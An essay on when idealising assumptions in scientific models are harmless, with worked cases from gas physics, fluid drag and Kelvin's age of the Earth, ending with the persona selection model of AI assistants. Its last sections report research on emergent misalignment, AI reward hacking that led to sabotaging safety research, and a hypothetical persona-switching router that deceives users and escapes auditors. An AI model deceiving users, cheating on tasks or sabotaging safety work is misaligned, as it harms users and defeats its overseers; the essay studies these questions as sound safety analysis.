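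For carbon dioxide, textbooks commonly give *a* = 3.64 bar litre² per mole² and *b* = 0.0427 litres per mole. At 300 kelvin (27°C), one mole would exert these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas | With molecular size only | With size and attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.999 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 5 litres | 4.99 bar | 5.03 bar | 4.89 bar |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 54.5 bar | 40.0 bar |

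In the first row, where the gas is at about atmospheric pressure, the two omissions together cause an error of less than half a per cent. By the last row, the ideal gas law overstates the pressure by a quarter. The two omissions cause errors in opposite directions, so correcting only for the size of the molecules would make the answer in the last row worse.

An ideal gas also can't condense into a liquid, however cold it gets. According to *p* = *RT*/*V*, each pressure at a given temperature goes with exactly one volume, whereas a boiling liquid and its vapour have different volumes at the same pressure. Van der Waals's equation is cubic in *V*, and below a temperature called the critical temperature it has three solutions over a range of pressures. The smallest volume corresponds to the liquid and the largest to the gas, while the middle one is unstable. For carbon dioxide the critical temperature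 is about 31°C. The Irish chemist Thomas Andrews had found in the 1860s that above roughly this temperature no amount of pressure would produce a separate liquid.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tabulated values of *a* and *b* are chosen to reproduce the critical temperature and pressure. A fairer test is *pV*/*RT* at the critical point, which van der Waals's equation predicts to be 3/8, or 0.375, for every gas, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. The English chemist Sydney Young measured 1/3.77, or about 0.265. The equation explains why gases condense, but it overstates this number by about 40%.

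In his Nobel lecture, *The equation of state for gases and liquids*, van der Waals (1910) complained that he "never expected" his equation to match experiments numerically with *a* and *b* held constant, yet people almost always acted as though he had. His thesis had emphasised that *b* varies. For carbon dioxide he had used values from 0.0023 in a very dilute gas down to 0.001565 when it was strongly compressed, a drop of nearly a third.

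Van der Waals explained why so few readers took seriously his warning that *b* varies. In his thesis, he had held *b* constant when he calculated the critical point, because he believed it would hardly have changed by then. He later found that this was a mistake, but most readers followed the prominent calculation rather than the warning. In 1910 he still hadn't found the law by which *b* decreases, and he told his audience that the problem was with him even in his dreams.

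### Drag without viscosity

In the mid-eighteenth century, the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert calculated the force on a body moving steadily through a fluid. He left out viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water, and his calculation gave no drag.

A ball 10 centimetres across moving through still air at 10 metres per second shows how this happens. If air had no friction, it would approach the ball at 10 metres per second relative to the ball, stop at the nose, speed up to 15 metres per second around the middle and stop again at the tail. In such a fluid, pressure is high where the flow is slow and low where it is fast. Compared with the surrounding air, the pressure would be about 60 pascals higher at the nose, 75 lower around the middle and 60 higher at the tail. The pressures on the back half mirror those on the front half, so the forward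 and backward forces would cancel, leaving no drag. The measured drag on such a ball is about 0.2 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 grams.

Anyone who has rowed a boat knows that water resists it, so finding this error took no experiment. D'Alembert knew it too, and in 1768 he published the result as a paradox for other mathematicians to explain. He had no viscosity term to set to zero, because Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes did not work out how to include viscosity in the equations of fluid motion until the next century. Even then it was hard to see how viscosity could be responsible. Physicists estimate its importance with the Reynolds number, which is the speed times the size of the body, divided by the viscosity per unit of density. For the ball it is about 67,000, so a physicist might reasonably have concluded that viscosity would change the answer by a tiny fraction of one per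 cent.

Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, explained the result in a short talk at a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg in 1904. Any fluid with some viscosity, however small, sticks to a solid surface. The air touching the ball therefore moves with it, while the air a short distance away slides past at full speed. Viscosity can't be neglected in the thin region between the two, which Prandtl called the boundary layer.

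The thickness of the layer follows from a rough balance between friction and the fluid's inertia. Let *U* be the speed of the flow, *L* the size of the body, *δ* the thickness of the layer and *ν* the viscosity per unit of density. Friction changes the speed of the fluid in the layer at a rate of about *νU*/*δ*², and fluid moving past the body speeds up or slows down at a rate of about *U*²/*L*. These rates are equal when *δ* is about √(*νL*/*U*), which for the ball is 0.4 millimetres. If the viscosity were a hundred times smaller, the layer would be ten times thinner, but the speed would change ten times more steeply across it, so friction would still matter there.

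A boundary layer less than a millimetre thick can change the flow around the whole ball. Beyond the widest part, air has to move towards the high pressure at the tail. In d'Alembert's fluid, it has just enough speed to get there. In a real fluid, the air in the boundary layer has lost speed to friction, so it stops and turns back. The main flow then breaks away from the surface and leaves a churning wake behind the ball. Pressure in the wake stays low, so almost nothing balances the backward push on the ball's nose.

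Halving the viscosity of the air would hardly change the drag on this ball, because the flow would still break away from it in much the same place. The drag vanishes only when the viscosity is exactly zero. D'Alembert's perfect fluid is therefore a clear case of the problem that worried Norton, in which an imaginary system at the limit behaves quite unlike the real systems that approach it.

Prandtl kept the older theory for the flow outside the boundary layer, where friction is negligible, and treated the layer separately. On a slender wing at a shallow angle, the flow stays attached almost to the rear edge, so engineers could calculate the pressures over most of the wing as if the air had no viscosity. They couldn't calculate the drag that way, because most of it came from friction in the layer. That friction shrinks only with the square root of the viscosity if the flow in the layer is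 smooth.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin in 1892, used the Earth's internal heat to estimate how long ago the planet solidified. Miners knew that rock gets warmer with depth. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as molten rock at a single temperature, that its surface then cooled quickly, and that heat had since escaped from below only by conduction through rock that did not move. As the outer rock cools, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so Kelvin could use the present rate of increase to calculate how long the cooling had lasted.

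Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction let Kelvin write the Earth's age as *t* = *T*²/(π*κG*²). Here *T* is the starting temperature relative to the surface, *G* is the rise in temperature per unit of depth and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. In modern units, he took *T* as about 3,900°C, *G* as 36.5°C per kilometre and *κ* as 1.18 square millimetres per second, which gives 98 million years. The answer depends on the square of the starting temperature, which he knew poorly. With 5,600°C he got about 200 million years.

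Kelvin wrote that "we must allow very wide limits" on an estimate such as his 98 million years, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Note on Sir William Thomson's Arguments for the Age of the Earth*. He thought that, "with much probability", the Earth had solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. He set the limits so wide because little was known about how rock conducts and stores heat at high temperatures, or about how much heat it gives off when it solidifies. The range allowed for errors in the numbers that went into his formula, but not for the possibility that heat moved through the interior in some other way.

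Thomson was much less cautious about what followed from the estimate. Many British geologists then held that the Earth had stayed much the same over immense periods. In the same paper, *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Thomson called it "impossible" that theories assuming a steady sun and steady storms for a million years could be wholly true. Three years later he read a paper titled *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted*.

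John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in the assumption about conduction. In Kelvin's model, rock more than about 200 kilometres down would hardly have cooled in 98 million years, so nearly all the Earth's heat would remain inside and only a thin outer shell would supply what escapes. Perry argued in 1895 that if heat moves more easily in the deep interior, for instance because hot material there slowly flows, the interior can keep resupplying the shell. The steep rise in temperature near the surface then lasts far longer.

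A simplified version of Perry's argument shows how much a flowing interior changes the estimate. It assumes a solid crust 50 kilometres thick over an interior so well stirred that its temperature is the same throughout. To produce the observed gradient of 36.5°C per kilometre across the crust, the interior must now be at about 1,800°C. With Kelvin's own values for the starting temperature and for the rock, the whole Earth would need about 2.2 billion years to cool that far. Lienhard reports that Perry arrived at an age of two or three billion years. The possibility that the interior flows was enough to leave Kelvin's upper limit of 400 million years without support, so Perry didn't have to prove that it does.

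Perry "attempted and failed to convince the establishment of the day", according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*. But Kelvin himself conceded, in a letter that *Nature* printed in January 1895 along with Perry's argument, that he should perhaps have set the upper limit for the Earth's age at 4,000 million years instead of 400 million. He added that this would not help the geologists, because calculations of how long the Sun could have been shining allowed only a few tens of millions of years. Those calculations left out nuclear fusion, which keeps the Sun hot and had not yet been discovered.

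Meanwhile, better measurements made the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. In 1893 the American geologist Clarence King used new laboratory data on molten rock to put the starting temperature at about 1,950°C, half of Kelvin's figure. Halving the temperature divides the age by four, and King got 24 million years. This persuaded Kelvin, who announced in 1897 that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, and probably much nearer to 20. He narrowed his range by more than nine tenths because the new data had removed much of the uncertainty he had warned about in 1862.

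Geologists later dated rocks by the decay of radioactive elements, and the accepted age of the Earth is now about 4.5 billion years. The closest Kelvin came was the limit of 4 billion years that he briefly conceded to Perry. His answer was wrong because of the omission Perry had pointed out, though many people have supposed it was because he didn't know that radioactivity heats the Earth. England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, added the known distribution of radioactive heat to his calculation and found that it did not overturn his conclusion. If heat travels only by conduction, most of what radioactive elements produce at great depth can't reach the surface in 100 million years.

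## When an idealising assumption is harmless

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the value the model predicts (quoted in Rice 2018, *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*). By this definition, Galileo could safely ignore the air when he dropped an iron ball, but it was not safe for Kelvin to ignore the possibility that the Earth's interior flows.

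An author who calls an idealising assumption harmless should be able to defend four claims: that the omission has only a small effect on the answer to the question asked; that the effect stays small when it accumulates or when someone extrapolates from the result; that the omitted feature isn't correlated with whatever the model varies; and that the result changes smoothly as the author relaxes the assumption.

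### Small for the question asked

Suppose an AI agent makes an error on 5% of the steps in a task, and a researcher models each step as succeeding with probability 0.95. The model leaves out the agent's ability to notice and repair half its errors. With repairs, the probability that a step succeeds is 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975.

If the researcher only needs the success rate of a single step to within five percentage points, ignoring repairs is harmless, because it lowers the estimate by only 2.5 points. But if a company used the same model to decide how many people to hire to fix failed steps, it would hire about twice as many as it needs, because the model predicts 50 failures in every 1,000 steps when there will be about 25. The same omission can therefore have a small effect on one quantity and a large effect on another.

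### Small after many steps

Suppose a task succeeds only if every step does, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance that a task of *n* steps succeeds is then 0.95ⁿ without repairs and 0.975ⁿ with them.

| Steps | Ignoring repairs | With repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 11 points |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 24 points |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 21 points |
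| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 7 points |

At 20 steps, the model predicts that the agent will probably fail, when it will probably succeed. The errors accumulate because ignoring repairs always makes the agent look worse. Omissions that sometimes raise the estimate and sometimes lower it can partly cancel out.

After about 27 steps, the gap in percentage points between the predicted and actual chance of finishing shrinks, because the agent usually fails either way. But the omission isn't becoming harmless, since at 100 steps the agent is 13 times as likely to finish as the model predicts. The model also predicts that the agent's chance of finishing falls to one half at between 13 and 14 steps, when it actually does so at about 27.

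A check on short tasks would reveal little of this. In 100 runs of a two-step task, the researcher should expect about 90 successes if the agent makes no repairs and 95 if it does. Chance alone often shifts the count by about three. A researcher who got 92 successes could reasonably keep the simpler model, and would then be badly wrong about 20-step tasks.

### Unrelated to what the model varies

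Researchers often want to know how much one thing changes when they change another. Suppose that an agent's score on a test, *y*, depends on the hours of computing time it gets, *x*, and on the number of software tools it has, *z*:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cz*

Each extra hour adds *b* points and each extra tool adds *c* points. Now suppose that a researcher has records of many runs but leaves out the tools, and fits a straight line to score against time. The slope of that line depends on whether runs with more time also had more tools. We can write the number of tools as *z* = *e* + *dx* + *u*, where *d* is the slope of *z* on *x* and *u* is the part of *z* that is uncorrelated with *x*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

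*y* = (*a* + *ce*) + (*b* + *cd*)*x* + *cu*

The fitted slope is therefore *b* + *cd*, where the researcher wanted *b*. Statisticians call the extra *cd* omitted-variable bias.

Suppose *b* = 2, *c* = 3, and testers tend to add one tool for every two extra hours, so *d* = 0.5. The fitted slope is then 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. The researcher would credit each hour with 3.5 points, although 1.5 of them come from the tools. If testers instead hand out tools without regard to time, *d* is 0 and the fitted slope is 2, which is correct.

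In this second case, leaving out the tools is harmless for estimating the slope, even though each tool still adds three points, more than an hour of computing does. An omission can therefore be harmless even when the omitted feature has a sizeable effect. But the line can't be used to predict how an agent with no tools would score, because its constant now includes the tools' average contribution.

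The biased slope of 3.5 points per hour predicts well how scores will rise as long as testers keep adding tools along with time. It is a poor prediction for a laboratory that buys more computing time but leaves the tools unchanged.

Rice (2022), in *Leveraging Distortions*, discusses two models with the same structure, proposed by the philosopher Jennifer Jhun. One predicts lifetime income from a person's years of education alone, and the other adds the parents' years of education. If educated parents tend to have educated children and also help them earn more in other ways, the simpler model will overstate how much an extra year of school adds to income. Rice argues that whether either model can replace the other is an empirical question, and depends on the pattern the economist wants to explain.

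### No jump when the assumption is relaxed

An author who makes a nearly true assumption may expect a nearly right result. According to Ronald Laymon, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, for this to work, a real system's behaviour must come closer to the ideal system's as the real system comes closer to the ideal one.

Suppose a laboratory assumes an agent cannot guess a server's password, when it actually has a one-in-a-million chance per guess. If the server allows 1,000 guesses, the agent gets in about 0.1% of the time, and a smaller chance per guess would bring this closer to zero, so the assumption is harmless for most purposes. But if the server allows unlimited guesses, an agent with any chance at all will eventually get in. To justify the assumption in that case, the laboratory would have to show that the chance is exactly zero, not just tiny.

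If an agent has unlimited guesses, its chance of getting into a server jumps from zero to certainty once each guess has any chance of being right. Drag on a body jumps in a similar way when d'Alembert's frictionless fluid is given even slight friction. No real server accepts unlimited guesses, so in practice the agent's chance would rise steeply rather than jump. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, an agent with a million guesses gets in 63% of the time.

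A result can also reverse when someone relaxes several assumptions together. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens built models of how scientists divide up research. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) weakened the models' idealisations in a series of simulations. Under certain conditions, the models then predicted outcomes qualitatively opposite to the original ones. Such a reversal can be sudden or gradual, but either way you can't detect it by judging how realistic the assumptions sound.

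### Adding the feature back

The most direct check is to add the omitted feature to the model and see what changes, which Ernan McMullin called de-idealisation. If the result is much the same, it did not depend on the assumption, and the original model was roughly right about the features that matter. According to Rice, McMullin accepted false assumptions made to simplify the mathematics, as long as scientists could in principle replace them later.

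De-idealising the agent example requires one new number, the share of errors that the agent repairs. If that share is one half, the single-step answer barely changes, but the 20-step answer rises from 36% to 60%. The researcher has to think of repairs in the first place, though, and then measure that share. Many of Kelvin's contemporaries would have approved his model because they didn't consider that the Earth's interior might flow.

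Adding one feature back can also make a model worse if another omission had been offsetting its absence, as happened when molecular size was added back to a model of compressed carbon dioxide. *Deidealization: No Easy Reversals* describes de-idealisation as both habitual and challenging in economics, where policy makers and citizens expect models they can apply.

### Comparing models that make different assumptions

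When nobody knows the right correction, researchers can try several. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed comparing models of the same thing with different simplifying assumptions. If the models all gave the same result, he called it a robust theorem, meaning that it depended relatively little on the details of any one model. Economists use the same reasoning about the assumption that people are selfish. If a different assumption gives the same result, some philosophers conclude that selfishness wasn't important to the explanation.

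Our researcher could run the 20-step model with different repair rates. The agent finishes 36% of the time if it repairs none of its errors, 60% if it repairs half and 78% if it repairs three quarters. The claim "the agent fails at least a fifth of the time" is true in all three versions, but "the agent usually fails" is true only in the first, so the researcher shouldn't publish that second claim without measuring the repair rate.

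Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that robustness analysis is a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Michael Weisberg wrote *Robustness Analysis* to answer them. The example illustrates their worry, because comparing the three calculations adds no observation of the agent, and all three assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agent gets confused in half of its runs, where it makes errors on 10% of steps, and makes no errors in the other half. Its average error rate is still 5%, but it now finishes 20 steps 56% of the time even if it repairs nothing. The independence assumption therefore matters almost as much as the repairs do.

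*Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends robustness analysis for cases in which the different assumptions together cover the possibilities. The repair rate is such a case, because the agent must repair somewhere between none and all of its errors. If errors are independent and repairs do no damage, the author can claim that the agent will finish 20 steps at least 36% of the time, whatever its repair rate. Robustness analysis need not remove a theory's false assumptions, however, and *True Lies* argues that while they remain, scientists are not justified in believing that the theory is true.

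### Estimating the omitted terms

Particle physicists can sometimes estimate how large an omission is before they know what they have omitted. They use effective field theories, which describe what happens at low energies without including particles too heavy to appear there. The heavy particles still have slight effects, which physicists represent with a series of extra terms containing increasing powers of *E*/*M*, where *E* is the energy of the process and *M* is the energy needed to make the lightest omitted particle. If *E*/*M* is one hundredth, terms with its square should change the answer by roughly one part in ten thousand.

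Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay contains the standard example of a harmless idealising assumption. It treats the particles as interacting at a single point, but the interaction is actually carried between them by a heavy particle called the W boson, which physicists first observed in 1983. The same theory describes the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. A muon has about 1/760 of the W boson's mass, and the first correction for the W boson contains the square of that ratio, which is about two parts in a million. The full calculation puts the correction at about one part in a million.

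Physicists can also use the ratio to predict where the theory will fail. As the energy of a collision approaches the mass of the W boson, *E*/*M* approaches one. The later terms are then no longer smaller than the earlier ones, so physicists can't safely leave them out.

The estimate assumes that the unknown numbers multiplying each term are not very large and that no lighter particle remains undiscovered. Even so, most authors can offer far less. Someone who tests a chatbot with single messages, for example, has no comparable ratio for estimating how much the result would change in longer conversations.

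### A term for whatever the model gets wrong

Engineers and climate scientists often know that a computer model leaves things out but can't list them or estimate them one by one. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the combined error a term of its own. An observation *zᵢ*, made at a setting *xᵢ*, is then

*zᵢ* = *η*(*xᵢ*, *θ*) + *δ*(*xᵢ*) + *εᵢ*

Here *η* is what the model predicts with its adjustable numbers set to *θ*, and *ε* is measurement error. The new term *δ*, the model discrepancy, is the gap between the model and reality. Nobody knows its shape, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to possible curves.

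Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tried this on an invented machine that turns effort *x* into work *y*. The model is *y* = *βx*, where *β* is the work produced per unit of effort when nothing is lost. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*), so it loses about 5% of the ideal output at an effort of 1 and 17% at an effort of 4. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, lists the values of *β* that come from fitting the model with no discrepancy term, with the uncertainty of each:

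| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. With 91 observations at the higher efforts, the estimate is off by 17 times its stated uncertainty. As with the agent's tools, the losses grow with effort, so a line fitted against effort includes them in its slope.

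With the discrepancy term, the range of plausible values for *β* became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed 0.65. The problem is that for any value of *β*, some discrepancy curve makes the model fit perfectly. An analyst could choose *β* = 0.5 and attribute everything else to *δ*, and no observation would count against it. The term did help with prediction inside the range of the data, which stopped at an effort of 4. Predictions at an effort of 1.5 were good and improved with more observations, but at an effort of 6, more observations didn't help.

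Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they also included realistic information about the discrepancy. They specified that friction causes no shortfall at zero effort and that the shortfall grows as effort rises, so they already had to know something about the omitted feature.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) illustrates the same point with a simulated ball thrown downwards through air, with gravity set at 10 metres per second squared and a top falling speed of about 7 metres per second. Fitting a model without air to one second of the fall gives a gravity of 7.41. Li and Xiong's method separates the error caused by simplifying the model from the error caused by a wrong value for gravity, but the user has to supply the average size of the simplification error. Setting it to zero for the whole second gives 7.755. Setting it to zero only for the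 first half second, when the ball is slow and the air matters less, gives 8.941. To get 10, the user must enter 0.374 metres, which Li and Xiong could calculate only because they already knew the true value of gravity.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises readers to add a discrepancy term when a model leaves out important physical effects, and to choose the prior information about that term carefully.

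### Rice's objection

All these checks depend on researchers being able to remove, vary or measure a false assumption without changing the rest of the model. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models don't allow this. He thinks the usual defence of idealisation rests on three premises.

One premise, about the world, is that we can separate the contributions of the features that matter to a phenomenon from those of the features that don't. Rice's only comment on it is that he knows of no clear argument for it.

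Another premise is that we can separate what the model's accurate parts contribute from what its false parts contribute. If so, Rice argues, we should be able to remove the false parts and keep the contribution of the accurate ones intact. He considers what would happen if we tried this with the ideal gas law. Physicists derive the spread of molecular speeds in a gas by assuming, among other things, that the molecules don't interact and that their velocities are statistically independent. Without those assumptions the statistical method no longer applies, so removing them doesn't leave an accurate remainder. Ronald Fisher built population genetics on similar assumptions, including an infinitely large population.

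The remaining premise, which connects the two, is that a good model is accurate about what matters and false only about what doesn't. Rice's counterexample is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. If two versions of a gene have frequencies *p* and *q*, the three possible pairings have frequencies *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². If *p* is 0.6, these are 36%, 48% and 16% in every generation. The model assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration, all of which affect how real populations evolve.

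Rice concludes that such models are distorted as a whole. He argues that scientists can still use one to explain a real system if the two belong to the same universality class, a group of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differing in their details. For example, in one model of a fluid, point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid in six directions. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces many features of real flow.

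### Replies to Rice

Jay Odenbaugh replied that biologists can de-idealise the Hardy–Weinberg model, for example by adding selection. Rice answered that this destroys the equilibrium biologists were using the model to explain, and that their account of selection will itself be highly idealised. That is a fair point about explanation. But adding selection is a sensible approach for a biologist who instead wants to know how far a particular population will depart from 36%, 48% and 16%.

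D'Alessandro's *Leveraging Distortions* is a largely favourable review of Rice's 2021 book of the same name, but it complains that Rice seldom shows scientists saying that these models explain anything. Rice relies instead on his own judgement and that of other philosophers, and his opponents presumably judge the cases differently. D'Alessandro also finds it inconsistent that Rice says a well-known model of segregated cities falls short of a complete explanation, yet accepts the grid model of fluids, even though a textbook devotes a section to that model's known defects. D'Alessandro leaves it open whether some version of the premise about models can survive.

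There is also a dispute about universality, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over whether a model can explain a system's behaviour without sharing any of its features.

The agent example suggests that whether we can separate the contributions of a model's parts can depend on what we measure. Suppose that better tools halve the agent's errors and that the agent then repairs half of the remaining errors. Over 20 steps, the tools alone raise its success rate from 36% to 60%, and the repairs raise it further to 78%. The repairs add 18 points with the tools, but they added 24 without them, so they have no fixed contribution to the success rate. However, each change halves the failure rate per step, whichever comes first, so we can separate their contributions on that measure.

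Rice's argument also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a whole model against measurements. A chemist can find that the ideal gas law is accurate for carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure without deciding which of its assumptions explains the accuracy. But the chemist can't conclude from that evidence alone that any single assumption is harmless.

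## Theories of AI behaviour that say how much they cover

A theory's exhaustiveness is how much of its target's behaviour it accounts for. Chemists can measure how far carbon dioxide departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure the exhaustiveness of a theory about a chatbot. Anyone who proposes such a theory has to judge its coverage from arguments and indirect evidence.

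Two theories are useful examples because their proponents discuss the limits openly. The persona selection model describes what kind of thing an AI assistant is. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of when a robot would let a person turn it off.

### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes AI assistants as characters that a language model has learned to play. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To predict how a quarrel in a novel will continue, it has to represent what the people in it believe and want, so it learns to simulate many different characters, or personas. In post-training, developers have the resulting "base model" write the Assistant's lines in dialogues with a user, and they reinforce the answers they like. On this theory, post-training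 selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and people who talk to Claude are mostly talking to that character.

The fuller statement of *the persona selection model* has four parts. First, pre-training gives the language model a range of personas, some weighted more heavily than others. Second, each post-training example adds weight to the kinds of Assistant who would have given that answer and reduces the weight of those who would not. Third, the result is still a range of Assistants, and which one appears depends partly on chance and the preceding conversation. Fourth, the Assistant's traits are "a key determiner" of what the system does, so we should predict its behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

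To illustrate the updating with invented numbers, suppose that a language model starts with 90% of its weight on a competent, honest Assistant, 9% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, these Assistants would write insecure code 0.1%, 10% and 50% of the time, respectively. Developers then train the model on one insecure answer. Multiplying each weight by the chance of an insecure answer, then rescaling the weights to total 100%, gives 6% for the competent Assistant, 60% for the careless one and 34% for the malicious one. After a second such example, the malicious Assistant's weight rises to 74%.

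This is how the theory explains a result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that when they trained a language model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues argue that this is because writing bad code on request is no sign of malice. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for the public, describes the same pattern in Claude. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, and asking it to cheat during training prevented this.

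Other evidence comes from patterns of activity inside the networks that correspond to concepts. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's GPT-4o that controls misaligned behaviour and is also active when the network reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found one that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. It was already present in base models, before any post-training.

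*The persona selection model* also lists five claims that it does not make: that the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, that post-training teaches no new skills (such as using the format in which Claude calls software tools), that the Assistant is the same in every conversation, that the language model always stays in character, and that it plays the character well. Because of the first disclaimer, the theory does not represent goals that belong to something other than the Assistant, and "not represented" is the weakest of the four statuses a behaviour can have. The other disclaimers are reasonable too, but each rules out a kind of observation that might otherwise have counted as evidence against the theory.

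### What might be behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues frame exhaustiveness as the question of whether an AI system could still surprise us if we fully understood the Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals. They care most about agency, which they define as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred ones. If all of a system's agency belongs to the Assistant, developers can make the system safe by ensuring that the Assistant has safe intentions.

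The shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that AI researchers have adopted as a mascot, represents one end of the range of views. On this view, the language model itself has goals, perhaps very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. It could distort the Assistant's behaviour or, in an extreme situation unlike any in its training, stop playing the Assistant altogether.

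At the other end is the view that the language model is like an operating system or a neutral simulator. It has no goals of its own, and it controls the Assistant only in the sense that the laws of physics control us. In the strict version of this view, a post-trained language model still only predicts text. A more relaxed version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as they don't introduce new agency.

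The router view is in between. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism that picks which persona to play, and that its choices can serve a goal no persona has. For example, a language model trained to hold users' attention might learn to try one persona after another until the user responds. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude compared with the personas. Its goal would be easy to guess from the training, it might not work in unfamiliar situations, and the text users read would still sound like some persona.

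One example of a dishonest router has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the language model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so in the second case the system deceives its users without any persona lying, and an auditor who looked only for dishonest personas would miss the deception.

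There may be other personas between the language model and the Assistant. An actor with its own aims might be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not. Or the language model might be generating a story in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt without planning to.

| View | What has goals | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The language model itself | No |
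| Router | The personas and, in a limited way, the mechanism that picks them | No |
| Unfaithful actor | Another persona, which plays the Assistant | No |
| Story | The Assistant and, arguably, the plot | No |
| Operating system | The Assistant | Yes |

### Reasons to expect wide coverage

Agency does not require personas. Neural networks that started from random values have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, and no character is behind their moves. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think AI assistants are different.

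Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. For example, a base model can write good code but often doesn't, because a lot of the code it learned from was poor. The less post-training adds, the more of the system's behaviour must come from personas already in the base model. The evidence that post-training adds little is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pre-training text, whereas Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to acquire the skill from scratch.

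The other reason is that playing a character is an easy way to do well in post-training. Nearly all the training consists of dialogues, and developers reward answers that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give. A base model can already simulate people who pursue goals, and training probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms before building new ones. Marks and colleagues compare this to how vertebrates evolved wings, flippers and arms from the same set of forelimb bones.

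Heavier post-training could weaken both reasons. It gives a language model more opportunity to learn things from scratch, including agency that belongs to no persona. Playing a character could also stop being the easy solution if developers train systems for work that no character in the pre-training text does, such as reading industrial sensors or directly running hundreds of factories. On the other hand, each new collection of pre-training text contains more writing about earlier chatbots, which gives later models a fuller AI character to imitate.

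Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not feel that their theory had become a worse predictor. They present this as an intuition and do not count the predictions that came true or failed. Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident about how complete it is and whether it will remain a good description.

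Marks and colleagues are less careful in their practical advice. They suggest that dangerous behaviour "won't arise from unpredictable alien drives", so auditors can look for familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. This advice would have to change if a shoggoth existed, so here they are assuming that there isn't one, no longer leaving the question open. They do make the advice conditional on the theory being a good model of AI behaviour, but they state that condition several pages earlier, and an auditor who reads only the advice won't see it.

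### A coin flip in the user's voice

One of their experiments tests whether post-training affects only the Assistant's lines. The language model receives an unfinished message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means finding the probability that two dice add up to 7, and tails means writing a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message breaks off just before the user says how the coin landed, and the language model continues it.

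Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In earlier tests by Anthropic, the dice problem was one of the tasks it most preferred, and the poison program was one of those it least preferred. Marks and colleagues then paired five preferred tasks with five unwelcome ones and put each task on both sides of the coin. This made 50 versions and ruled out a simple bias toward the word "heads". Across these versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, counting only the two possible results. The base model it was built from typically gave the preferred outcome a probability near 50%.

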